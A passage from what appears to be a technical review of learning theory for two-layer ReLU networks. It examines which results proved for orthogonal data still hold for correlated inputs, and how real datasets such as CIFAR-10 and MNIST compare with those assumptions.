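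By the same reasoning, augmentation should leave less for self-distillation to recover. But Pham and colleagues found that, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, self-distillation added 1.4 points without strong augmentation and 2.5 points with it. The multi-view model might plausibly explain this, because one of the augmentations, Cutout, blanks out part of each image and so creates more single-feature examples. However, the model would then be consistent with either result.

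The share of single-feature examples can also be adjusted. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the multi-view model to adversarial training and uses 40% single-feature examples, where Allen-Zhu and Li used 20%. A network that learns one feature per class would then misclassify about 20% of the data instead of 10%.

Measuring the true share would require identifying an image's features without relying on what a network has learned. Chidambaram and colleagues call direct verification on images "tricky" for this reason. They instead attached an image from a different class to each training image, always pairing the same two classes, and removed the attached images at test time. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 69.3% with standard training and 53.6% with midpoint mixup. They had first tried adding random orthogonal vectors, which are closer to the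 theory, but the networks fitted the training set immediately and test errors rose nearly to the level of guessing, too high to compare the methods usefully.

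## How far the proofs survive when data are not orthogonal

Most of the theorems so far require certain inner products to be zero or very small. Some of their conclusions still hold when the data are much more strongly correlated than the proofs allow. Others change, and for some it is not known whether they hold.

### What correlation adds to the equations

When the inputs are orthonormal and the loss is the squared error, a neuron's response to an example changes only because of the error on that example. If the inputs have length 1 but aren't orthogonal, the same calculation gives

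d(wⱼ·xₖ)/dt = (aⱼ/n) · [rₖ + Σ rᵢ(xᵢ·xₖ)].

The sum runs over the other examples on which neuron j is active, and it is zero when the data are orthogonal. Without orthogonality, errors on these other examples can raise the neuron's response to an example on which it is inactive, and so make it active. The response can also fall when it should rise.

As with the noise vectors in the patch model, many tiny terms can add up to a large one. Take n = 1,000 random inputs in d = 10,000 dimensions, with errors of size 1. An example's own error contributes 1, while the other examples' errors together contribute about √(n/d), or 0.3, if their terms have random signs, but n/√d, or 10, if the terms all have the same sign. Proofs that allow for this worst case therefore need d to exceed n², which is 2.5 billion input coordinates for 50,000 examples.

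### Fitting every label with weakly correlated inputs

Dana and colleagues state their condition in terms of the matrix of inner products between different examples, with zeros on the diagonal. For inputs of length 1, the matrix must not stretch any vector by more than

(1/√n) × (smallest label / largest label),

where labels are compared by absolute value. For random inputs, the largest stretch is about 2√(n/d). With 100 examples and labels of ±1, it has to be below 0.1, which takes about 40,000 dimensions. If the largest label is ten times the smallest, it takes about 4 million.

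Under this condition, about log n neurons are still enough to fit every label with high probability, and the loss falls exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n. Unlike with orthogonal examples, a neuron can become inactive on an example it covers, so the proof follows whichever covering neuron currently responds most strongly. If the label is positive and this response is close to zero, the network's output is close to zero or negative, so the error is at least about as large as the label. The condition guarantees that such an error outweighs all the interactions combined, so the response rises again. At least one covering neuron therefore stays active on each example.

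The proof bounds the interactions very loosely. If the errors have size about 1, the vector of all n interaction sums has length at most about √(n/d) × √n = n/√d. If that length were spread evenly over the examples, each sum would be at most about √(n/d), and d would need to grow only in proportion to n. But the proof cannot rule out that a single example accounts for the whole length, so its bound on each sum is again about n/√d.

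To test how many examples a network can fit in practice, Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on random data in d = 100 dimensions, with n = 2,500 to 3,500 examples and a number of neurons proportional to log n. Training very likely reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 examples, and almost never did above 3,100. The theorem covers only about √d examples, or 10 if we ignore constants. When they varied the dimension, the threshold grew in proportion to d, so they think a proof for n proportional to d is feasible, though it would probably need new techniques. Above the threshold, training still reduced the loss to about 0.6% of its starting value. Networks of the same width that fit all the data still existed, but training didn't find them.

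A better bound on the interactions would explain only part of this gap. With 3,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, the typical cosine between two inputs is 0.1. Even if the interactions have random signs and partly cancel, they add up to about √3,000 × 0.1, or 5.5 times an example's own error. These inputs are too far from orthogonal for the proof's argument to apply, so training must fit all the labels for some other reason.

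Some strong correlations do not break the proofs. Dana and colleagues show that their method also works for 2d examples made up of d orthogonal vectors and their negatives. The inner product of x and −x is as large in magnitude as it can be, but no neuron is active on both, so the two examples never contribute to the same neuron's gradient. Correlation may also speed up training. For orthogonal examples, the rate of convergence falls towards zero as n grows. Dana and colleagues call this an artefact of orthogonality, since interactions between inputs should accelerate learning.

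### Benign overfitting in fewer dimensions

*Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about test error without the n² condition, requiring d to be only a constant times n. Each input is a class pattern of length √γ, with its sign set by the true label, plus random noise of length about √(1 − γ) at right angles to the pattern. The training set contains k wrong labels. The network is trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)). This loss is zero once yf(x) is at least 1 for every training example, so training can stop after finitely many steps.

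Karhadkar and colleagues consider all the noise vectors at once instead of bounding each example's interactions separately. If d is a large enough multiple of n, the length of any combination c₁ξ₁ + … + cₙξₙ of the noise vectors is within constant factors of √(c₁² + … + cₙ²). For 1,000 noise vectors of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, these factors are about 0.7 and 1.3, even though the worst-case sum of interactions is 10.

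Fitting k examples through their noise requires a weight vector of length about √k. If the class pattern is much shorter than the noise, a linear classifier that uses the pattern and memorises only the k wrong labels therefore has length of order √(1/γ + k), while one that memorises all n examples has length of order √n. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that the trained network fits every label and that its weights, adjusted for the number of neurons, are at most a constant factor larger than those of the shortest linear classifier that does so. If k is a small enough share of n and γ is at least of order 1/k, memorising everything would require weights larger than this bound allows, so the network has to use the pattern. The memorised noise then changes the output on a new example by only about √(k/d).

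The resulting bound on test error is exp(−Cα²d/k), where α is the leaky slope and C is a constant. When γ is below the order of α³/d, the network still fits the training set, but its test error is at least 1/8. If we ignore α and the constants and set d = 10,000 and k = 50, overfitting is benign when the pattern is at least 14% as long as the noise, and harmful when it is less than 1% as long. The theorems don't cover the range in between. For 1,000 examples, the threshold that Kou and colleagues found for ReLU networks is about 2%, which falls inside that range.

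If d, n and k all grow in proportion, the bound stays fixed instead of approaching zero. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of exp(−Cd/(αk)), with a different constant, so the failure to approach zero isn't just a weakness of the proof.

These results allow a lower dimension but have other restrictions. The training set must be linearly separable, which is automatic here when d is at least n. Only the first layer is trained, and the single class pattern excludes data such as the XOR clusters. The activation has to be leaky ReLU because the proof resembles the classical one for the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers, and needs every update to move the weights towards a good linear classifier by some minimum amount. Leaky ReLU ensures this because every example affects every neuron with a slope of at least α. The guarantee weakens as α shrinks and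 disappears at α = 0, which is the ordinary ReLU. The proof also doesn't follow individual neurons, so it can't show which features they learn.

### Neurons that turn while they grow

When the examples are orthogonal and the starting weights are small, neurons first turn and then grow in a fixed direction. Correlated examples can make these two phases overlap, even if there are only two.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with labels 3 and 4, have an inner product of 0.6. A small positive neuron that is active on both turns towards 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 3.2), which is about 31 degrees above the horizontal axis. If it kept growing in this direction, it would fit the first label when its output on the second input was only 3.2. The remaining error on the second input turns the neuron further, and it fits both labels only at about 43 degrees. With orthogonal inputs, both errors would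 have reached zero together without the neuron turning further.

Boursier and colleagues trained a network of 60 neurons on five one-dimensional points, each with an added coordinate of 1. Two groups of neurons grew at first, where orthogonal data would have produced one. Both groups changed direction as they grew, and again as training left the intermediate saddle. The network still fitted all five points with a function that had few bends, and its loss fell in steps, as it does with orthogonal data.

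Boursier and colleagues say that their proof extends easily to inner products of about the same size as the starting weights. If the weights start at one millionth, the inner products can be only a few millionths. To test larger inner products, they trained 200 neurons on 75 random inputs in 150 dimensions, where a typical cosine is about 0.08. The neurons formed two clusters, which grew one after the other with a plateau in between, much as the theory predicts for orthogonal data. But towards the end, the neurons moved away from the directions of the two clusters. Two principal components accounted for about 80% of the variation in the final weights, so the network was only roughly equivalent to one with two neurons.

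### When alignment prevents the network from fitting

Stronger correlation can prevent training from reaching zero loss. While the weights are small, a positive neuron turns towards the label-weighted sum of the examples on which it is active. It can settle in that direction only if a neuron pointing that way would be active on the same examples.

If the examples are orthogonal and all the labels are positive, every group of examples passes this test. The sum of the first and third inputs, for instance, has a positive inner product with those two and zero with the rest. With n examples there are 2ⁿ − 1 such directions, so the neurons remain varied. If the inputs are positively correlated, the sum of one group's inputs also has positive inner products with examples outside the group. The neuron becomes active on those too and turns again, which leaves far fewer directions.

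In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove that this alignment happens for fairly general data when the starting weights are small enough. It can leave the neurons of a very wide network pointing in only a few directions. They also construct a simple dataset on which gradient flow never fits all the labels, even with infinitely many neurons. Adding neurons doesn't help because the new ones align with the same few directions.

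Failing to fit the training set can help a network generalise. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) shows that once the number of examples n is of order d·log d, the directions in which neurons can settle are close to those for an infinite dataset. For symmetric inputs and a linear target, there are only two such directions. The paper proves that in a regression problem of this kind with noisy labels, if n is at least of order d³·log d, the network ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever its width. It therefore learns the linear relationship and largely ignores the noise in the labels. The training loss stays above zero, but the test loss is close to the best possible. This differs from benign overfitting, in which the network fits the noise without much harm to its test performance.

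In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, theory guarantees that training fits about 10 examples. For a linear problem, it also guarantees that training doesn't fit 5 million. In experiments by Dana and colleagues, training stopped fitting the examples when there were about 3,000 of them. The three results use different set-ups, so they don't define a single threshold, but they show how wide a range remains unexplained.

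### Two neurons that average before they specialise

Orthogonal features don't guarantee that neurons specialise straight away. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons, called teachers, whose directions are at most 90 degrees apart. The network being trained also has two neurons, with output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the training loss is the average over the whole distribution, as if there were infinitely many examples. Even if the teachers are orthogonal, a typical input has components along both directions, unlike an example from an orthogonal cluster.

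Starting from small weights, both neurons first turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the teachers. With orthogonal teachers, the average product of the target and the output of a unit-length neuron is about 0.76 along the bisector and 0.66 along either teacher. While the weights are small, averaging the two features therefore reduces the loss most. Both neurons grow to a length of about 0.76 along the bisector, where training approaches a saddle point.

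At this size the neurons start to affect each other through the error. Any small difference between the neurons along the line separating the teachers grows exponentially, and each neuron turns towards a different teacher. Li and colleagues prove that training recovers both teachers from almost every starting point. The delay before the neurons separate grows with the logarithm of the dimension, because random starting vectors in high dimension differ relatively little along any one direction. If the standard deviation of the starting weights is fixed, the theory suggests that the delay grows as ½·ln d, so going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions adds about 2.3 units of time. In their experiments, the fitted coefficients of ln d ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

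The two neurons separate because squared error includes an interaction between them. A correlation loss leaves this interaction out, so if training only maximised the correlation with the target, both neurons would stay at the bisector. The earlier result of Simsek, Bendjeddou and Hsu, that correlated features make averaging stable, uses a correlation loss, so averaging might be less stable with squared error.

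### Inputs that all point in similar directions

Strong positive correlation can make a complete analysis possible again. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) assumes that a single teacher neuron generates the labels and that every input is within 45 degrees of that neuron's weight vector. The two-input example above meets these conditions, because the teacher's weight vector, (3, 2.75), is about 43 degrees from the first input and 11 degrees from the second.

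The first phase of training resembles the one for orthogonally separable data. Positive neurons that are active on at least one input become active on all the others, and the negative neurons switch off. The network therefore needs only one positive neuron that is active on some input at the start. With 20 random neurons, the probability of having one is at least 99.7%, however many examples there are.

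The active neurons then grow and turn together. The hardest part of the proof shows that they never separate, by identifying a region that the sum of their contributions can't leave. The loss falls to zero, and as the starting scale shrinks, the final direction of every active neuron approaches the teacher's. The limiting network computes the same function as the teacher on every input. The theorems about orthogonal examples don't guarantee anything like this, but here the labels come from one neuron and the training inputs span the whole space.

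The trained network doesn't always have the smallest weights that fit the data. Boursier and colleagues had conjectured that small initialisation leads to the minimum-norm solution beyond the orthogonal case, but Chistikov and colleagues found datasets for which it doesn't. On these datasets, a second neuron can fit part of the labels on some examples while having negative inner products with the others, which the ReLU turns into zeros. Pointing away from those other examples can give this neuron a small enough norm that the total norm falls. Training never finds this smaller-norm solution, because all the active neurons stay aligned with one another. With orthogonal examples, pointing away from the other inputs would only increase the neuron's norm.

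Much of the range between these inputs and orthogonal ones has not been studied. Chistikov and colleagues expect it to be difficult to analyse, because bundles of neurons may split and gain or lose examples as they grow.

| Conclusion for orthogonal data | Condition on the correlated data | Does it persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training fits every label | Random inputs, d at least of order n² | Yes, with about log n neurons (Dana and colleagues) |
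| Training fits every label | Random inputs, n up to about 29 times d, tested at d = 100 | Yes in experiments, but without a proof |
| Training fits every label | Noisy linear regression, n at least of order d³·log d | No, the network ends near least squares (Boursier and Flammarion) |
| Overfitting is benign if the signal is strong enough | One class pattern plus noise, d proportional to n | Yes for leaky ReLU with hinge loss (Karhadkar and colleagues), unknown for ReLU |
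| Neurons keep their direction while they grow | Inner products much larger than the starting weights | Not in general (Boursier and colleagues) |
| Small initialisation selects the smallest norm | Every input within 45 degrees of one teacher neuron | Only for some datasets (Chistikov and colleagues) |
| Neurons specialise when each cluster has its own target | Cluster centres and predictive directions not orthogonal | Often, in the experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, but without a proof |
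| The starting weights determine the order in which neurons activate | Inner products well above zero | Unknown |

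## How real datasets compare with the assumptions

For random inputs, the theorem of Dana and colleagues requires the dimension d to be at least of order n², and the benign overfitting result of Karhadkar and colleagues requires d to be at least a constant times n. Common image datasets meet neither condition. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) describes CIFAR-10 as having 50,000 training images of 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers each, and MNIST as having 60,000 of 28 × 28 = 784. So n² is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 billion for MNIST. Ignoring constants, the theorem of Dana and colleagues covers at most about √d examples, which is 55 images from CIFAR-10 or 28 from MNIST.

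No linear change of coordinates can make the images satisfy Dana and colleagues' condition. If every image is rescaled to length 1, the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between all n images add up to n. At most d of them are non-zero, where d is the number of coordinates per image, so the largest is at least n/d. The condition concerns the same matrix with zeros on the diagonal, whose spectral norm is therefore at least n/d − 1, or about 15 for CIFAR-10. With labels of ±1, the condition allows at most 1/√n, or 0.0045.

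### Cosines and spectra

Real images are much more strongly correlated than this minimum. In *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024) compared 1,000 MNIST test images and found that most pairs had a cosine of roughly 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. They also divided the average cosine within classes by the average over all pairs. This ratio was 1.37 for MNIST and 1.05 for CIFAR-10, whereas with ten equally common classes it would be 10 if images from different classes were orthogonal.

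If the overall average for MNIST is 0.5, a ratio of 1.37 implies averages of about 0.69 within classes and 0.48 between them. For CIFAR-10, images from different classes are about 95% as similar as images from the same class. (These measurements come from the input layer of a brain-inspired network, which recodes continuous pixel values, so the ratio for raw colour pixels may differ.)

Part of the similarity between images arises because pixel values are never negative. Min and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the average image from images of the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. Images of the same digit then had mostly positive correlations, and images of different digits had mostly negative ones. They offer this as evidence that orthogonal separability approximately holds.

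However, subtracting the average produces some of this pattern in any dataset whose class means differ. The average inner product within a class, counting each image paired with itself, is the squared length of the class mean, so it can't be negative. After the subtraction, the class means weighted by class size add up to zero, so the inner products between classes must be negative on average. For K equally common classes with means of equal length, the average cosine between means is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three digits but only −0.11 for ten. The share of individual pairs with the wrong sign would be stronger evidence, because the theorem requires every pair to have the right sign.

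The variance of real data is also concentrated in a few directions. Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, note that covariance spectra often follow a power law, with the variance along the l-th strongest direction proportional to 1/l^(1+β). They estimate β at about 0.3 for CIFAR-5m, a larger dataset of CIFAR-10-style images.

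A power law changes the argument that high dimension makes vectors nearly orthogonal. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the different directions. The inner product of two independent inputs has standard deviation √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), and their squared lengths average λ₁ + λ₂ + …, so a typical cosine is about

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

If the variance is equal in all d directions, the typical cosine similarity between two independent, centred images has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. If the variance in the i-th direction instead falls as i^−(1+β), with β = 0.3, the similarity is about 0.32 in the same number of dimensions and would still be 0.29 in infinitely many. Increasing the resolution of images with such a spectrum therefore barely makes them more orthogonal.

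*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how an image can vary among its neighbours. The estimates are about 15 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. They can't be converted directly into cosines, because a curved 15-dimensional surface can extend in many more than 15 directions, but they do show how different images are from random vectors, which can vary in every direction.

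### Orthogonality in learned representations

The usual defence of these assumptions is that the vectors in a theorem can represent hidden causes of an image, or features computed by earlier layers of a network, rather than pixels. Min and Vidal, for example, tested their robust activation function on features that a pretrained network had extracted from photographs, because they expected those features to form clusters.

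Some learned representations are more orthogonal than their inputs. In the network of Ravichandran and colleagues, which learns without labels, most cosines between hidden activities were close to zero, partly because few units were active at once. For MNIST, the ratio of within-class to overall similarity rose from 1.37 in the inputs to 3.33 in the hidden activities. For CIFAR-10, it rose only from 1.05 to 1.28, so images from different classes were still about three quarters as similar as images from the same class. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2024) reports that a deep network produced nearly orthogonal classes on both datasets, but its training objective rewards that arrangement, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

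Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about ordinary classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and compared the weight vectors that the final layer uses for different classes. When the layer's input had as many dimensions as there were classes, the average absolute cosine between these vectors was 0.12 for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.26 and 0.08 for random directions.

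Ten vectors spread as evenly as possible have cosines of −0.11, so the CIFAR-10 classes are close to the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. The CIFAR-100 classes are further from it, because a hundred such vectors would have cosines of only −0.01. The deviations are also systematic. The pattern of cosines had a correlation of 0.92 between networks trained from different random seeds, and Stevinson and colleagues report that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lie closer together.

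Even a cosine as small as 0.06 matters, because the theorems add up many such terms. Even for clusters without internal noise, the result of Frei and colleagues requires the number of clusters times the largest cosine between centres to be at most about 0.1. If the feature clusters had the same cosines as these weight vectors, the product would be at least 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for CIFAR-100.

This defence also narrows what the theorems explain. If earlier layers have already made the features orthogonal, a two-layer theorem can describe how the last layers train on fixed features, but not how the earlier layers learned them. In ordinary training, the earlier layers keep changing while the last ones learn, so their inputs to the last layers aren't a fixed dataset.

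### More features than dimensions

Many networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so their features can't all be exactly orthogonal. In Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, some feature directions have non-zero inner products, but a decoder can still approximately recover how active each feature is. They give the example of ResNet-18, which distinguishes the 1,000 ImageNet classes using a 512-dimensional representation. The language model Llama 3 8B selects from more than 128,000 vocabulary items using 4,096 dimensions.

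Superposition rules out exact orthogonality but not near-orthogonality. The eigenvalue argument used for images shows that 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.03. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.015. The effect of these cosines depends on how many features are active at once. If feature j has direction vⱼ and activity aⱼ, and all directions have length 1, projecting the representation onto vⱼ gives

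aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. With 100 of them, each with activity 1 and a cosine of 0.015, the sum is about 0.15 if the signs are random and 1.5 if they are all the same. Sparse activity therefore makes the orthogonal approximation more accurate, but random signs are a further assumption.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to encode which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged these correlated features according to how often the words occur together, rather than in random directions, so that active words reinforced one another. In the usual account, which assumes sparse and uncorrelated features, overlap between features is noise that the ReLU has to filter out. Prieto and colleagues conclude that this account is incomplete for realistic data.

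Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between inputs directly. They trained small networks to compress evidence for seven classes into two dimensions and identify the class with the most evidence. With independent inputs, the arrangement of the class directions varied between random seeds. When pairs of classes tended to be active together, the two directions in each pair became orthogonal, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. A cyclic pattern of correlations, in which each class tended to be active with its neighbours, produced almost the same arrangement every time.

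Correlations shape the geometry in all these results, but in different ways. In the experiment with paired classes, features that occur together moved to right angles, while in the text experiment they overlapped usefully. The tasks may explain the difference. Classes that are active together compete for a single answer, so overlap causes mistakes, whereas when one word is present, another that often accompanies it is a reasonable guess. Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it.

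A middle position is that features are orthogonal between groups and correlated within them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a toy example in which the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails lie along a separate axis. Treating all five as independent directions would lose the relationships within each group.

### Which data are easy to memorise

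Data geometry also affects how easily a network can memorise. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues analyse this in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2026) using the step size of gradient descent. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is above 2/η, the distance grows, so gradient descent can't settle at that minimum. They study every two-layer ReLU network at which the loss's largest curvature is at most 2/η, however training reached it.

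The limit on curvature also limits the size of the neurons, but a neuron active on few examples counts for less because its contribution includes the square of the share of training examples on which it is active. That square is 0.25 for a neuron active on half the examples and 0.0001 for one active on 1% of them. Stability therefore restrains neurons active on many examples more than those active on only a few, which can grow large enough to memorise those examples.

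Whether such neurons are possible depends on how the data are arranged. A neuron with an adjustable threshold is active on one side of a hyperplane, and on a sphere a hyperplane can slice off a small cap around any single point. For inputs of length 1, the neuron

max(0, xᵢ·x − b)

is active on xᵢ alone if b lies between 1 and the largest inner product of xᵢ with any other example. If the examples are orthogonal, b = 1/2 works for all of them. One such neuron per example can fit any set of labels.

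Liang and colleagues prove that this kind of memorisation can be stable. For any n distinct points on the unit sphere, with labels no larger than D in absolute value, some network of at most n neurons fits every label with a largest curvature of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples labelled ±1, this bound is 1.003. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore satisfy the stability condition for any step size up to about 1.99.

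Moving the data away from the surface makes memorisation harder. In one family of distributions on a ball, the share of data within a distance ε of the surface is ε^α, so a small α puts most of the data near the surface. Liang and colleagues prove that with n training examples, the worst-case gap between training and test error, over networks satisfying their size limit, can't shrink faster than n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), up to constants. In five dimensions, ten times as much data lowers this bound by about 10% when α = 0.1 and about 80% when α = 5.

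Low-dimensional data are also harder to memorise. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), and the exponent doesn't depend on d. The bound still shrinks slowly for realistic m. Halving it takes 64 times as much data when m is 1, and about 17 billion times as much when m is 15, the estimate for MNIST. The theorem therefore gives a reason why low dimension helps, but it doesn't explain the accuracy of real networks.

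In 50 dimensions, Liang and colleagues trained networks on labels with noise of variance 1 and compared the outputs with the noise-free labels. For inputs on a sphere, the mean squared error was 1.02, which means the network had reproduced the noise. For inputs on 20 lines, it was 0.07. Most neurons in the first network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the second were active on 10% to 40%. They also trained a network on 30,000 MNIST images and on the same number of Gaussian inputs, with labels from the same rule. The network soon fitted the Gaussian data perfectly, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps.

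Independent Gaussian vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal and almost equal in length. In 10,000 dimensions, their lengths vary by about 0.7%. They therefore lie close to a sphere, where memorisation is easiest. This suggests that theorems about nearly orthogonal examples could exaggerate how readily networks memorise real images. It also agrees with Dana and colleagues' finding that such data are easy to fit with few neurons. Liang and colleagues ask whether networks are generally easier to optimise on data that are easy to memorise.

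This comparison has limits. The theorem about the sphere proves that stable memorising networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The error in the noise experiments measures memorisation of the training labels, so benign overfitting would also produce a value near 1. The comparison also depends on the thresholds. Without them, a neuron is active on about half of a large sample spread evenly over a sphere, and Liang and colleagues then obtain a bound of order n^(−1/4). With orthogonal examples, however, a neuron pointing along xᵢ is active only on xᵢ, even without a threshold.

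The 2025 preprint by Liang and colleagues adds that neurons responding to separate caps can give the examples in those caps orthogonal hidden representations. Orthogonality between classes in a hidden layer may help a network generalise, but orthogonality between individual examples makes their labels easier to memorise. An average cosine that mixes same-class and different-class pairs can't distinguish these cases.

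### Models that keep more of the structure

Several recent models remain simple enough for proofs while including some of the correlations that orthogonal examples leave out.

Worschech and Rosenow keep the power-law spectrum. Their inputs are Gaussian, a teacher network generates the labels, and the student network trains on each example only once. When the variances are equal, the error usually falls quickly, reaches a plateau and then falls exponentially. As the number of distinct variances increases, the plateau shortens and eventually disappears, and the final decline becomes a power law.

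The slower decline is easiest to explain for linear networks with a small step size. The student's error in each direction decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. The total error is a sum of many exponentials with very different rates, so it falls as t^(−β/(1+β)) over a long period, where t is training time. With β = 0.3, halving the error takes about 20 times as much training. Plateaus and exponential convergence in models with equal variances may therefore not carry over to real data. However, the model with unequal variances has no classes or clusters, and a network that sees each example once has little opportunity to memorise it.

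Cornacchia and Massoulié model redundancy between coordinates. A few hidden variables, each +1 or −1, determine the label, and every input coordinate is a noisy copy of one of them. Suppose there are three hidden variables with 100 copies each, and noise flips each copy with probability 0.2. The average of a variable's copies is then ±0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the network can recover the variable almost perfectly. Two inputs typically have a cosine of ±0.12 or ±0.36, however many coordinates there are.

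Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden variables from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d. The proof assumes the layers are trained one after the other, with a polynomial activation of degree at least 2^N for N hidden variables. In experiments with ordinary training and ReLU, the number of examples needed to learn the product of three hidden variables was roughly constant for large d.

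They also trained a network to identify three types of blood cell from gene activity. The genes formed correlated blocks, as the model assumes, and accuracy hardly changed when they used more than 200 genes. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the cell types were already well separated and the genes were added in order of variability, so the first 200 may have contained most of the useful information.

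The model keeps one kind of orthogonality. The directions that represent different hidden variables are exactly orthogonal because each variable affects its own set of coordinates. The variables are also independent.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) keeps the features orthogonal but drops the assumption that they are independent. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, an XOR rule. A third coordinate, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. Photographs can contain similar shortcuts, such as a background that usually indicates the object.

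The sign of x₃ alone predicts the label, whereas neither x₁ nor x₂ is informative on its own. The network therefore learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Once it classifies most examples correctly this way, their gradients shrink, and it learns little of the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even when the network has enough data that it would learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. Their preliminary evidence suggests that when λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the XOR rule as well but does not forget the shortcut.

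| Model | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law Gaussian inputs (Worschech and Rosenow) | Very unequal variances | Classes, clusters, repeated training on the same examples | Plateaus shorten and the error falls as a power law |
| Low-dimensional mixtures (Liang and colleagues) | Few directions of variation near each point | The path of training and what each neuron learns | Stable networks resist memorising |
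| Cluster-structured features (Cornacchia and Massoulié) | Groups of redundant coordinates | Correlation between groups, large numbers of hidden variables | The data needed hardly grow with dimension |
| XOR with a shortcut (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | A misleading feature correlated with the label | Overlap between feature directions | The shortcut suppresses the correct rule |

### The dispute about simplified data

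Researchers on both sides acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic. Cornacchia and Massoulié write that real data "rarely resemble" the unstructured Gaussian or random binary inputs of most theory. Min et al. and Town et al. concede their own assumptions are strong, and defend them mainly on the grounds that they make exact analysis possible.

The alternatives need strong assumptions too. Liang and colleagues list the restriction to two layers as a limitation, and note that their single-number measure of how easily data can be memorised works mainly for distributions that look the same in every direction. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the correlation in their proof's setting "extreme", but defend the setting on the grounds that it is well studied in both experiments and theory. The disagreement is therefore more about which properties of the data a simplified model can safely omit than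 about whether to simplify.

A data model with unrealistic assumptions can still explain a mechanism that doesn't depend on them. Some mechanisms in the orthogonal models seem to depend less on orthogonality than others. In the multi-view model, a network that has fitted most examples with one feature receives little gradient for learning another. The same effect occurs in the shortcut model, which uses a different dataset and activation, and the argument depends only on a feature that fits most examples early. By contrast, the rule that a ReLU neuron stays inactive on an example once it is inactive on it relies on zero inner products.

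### What a convincing test would measure

Stevinson and colleagues tested a prediction from artificial data on real images. Their theory predicts that an attack on an image will also change the scores of classes that are neither the original nor the target, in a pattern determined by the cosines between class vectors. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by limiting the number of dimensions before the final layer and varying the limit. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. They left the original and target classes out of the calculation because including them would have guaranteed some correlation. They acknowledge that their insights come mainly from simplified models and that the causes of vulnerability probably vary between networks.

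A similar test for orthogonal data would change the correlations between real images while keeping their labels. Whitening could do this by applying a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance. The cosine between two whitened CIFAR-10 images would typically be about 0.02. Researchers could start with 50 whitened images, which is close to the range of Dana and colleagues' theorem, then add more images and gradually restore the original variances. If the orthogonal theory describes the right mechanism, its predictions should gradually become less accurate. If they fail as soon as small correlations return, the mechanism probably depends on orthogonality.

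Whitening also amplifies faint details, which may be mostly noise, so the test would have to measure the signal-to-noise ratio at each stage and compare datasets with similar ratios. It should report both the average cosine and how much the matrix of inner products can stretch a vector.

Test accuracy alone would do little to distinguish the theories, since many of them predict that cleaner or more varied data improve it. More specific outcomes include when groups of neurons activate, which directions they settle in, and how much the prediction for an example changes when that example is left out of training. The loss curve should also differ between the models, with long plateaus and a final exponential decline for orthogonal examples with tiny starting weights, and shorter plateaus and a slower decline for data with a power-law spectrum. The test would need to use the same network, starting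 weights and loss function for both predictions, because the existing theorems differ in all of these as well as in their assumptions about data.

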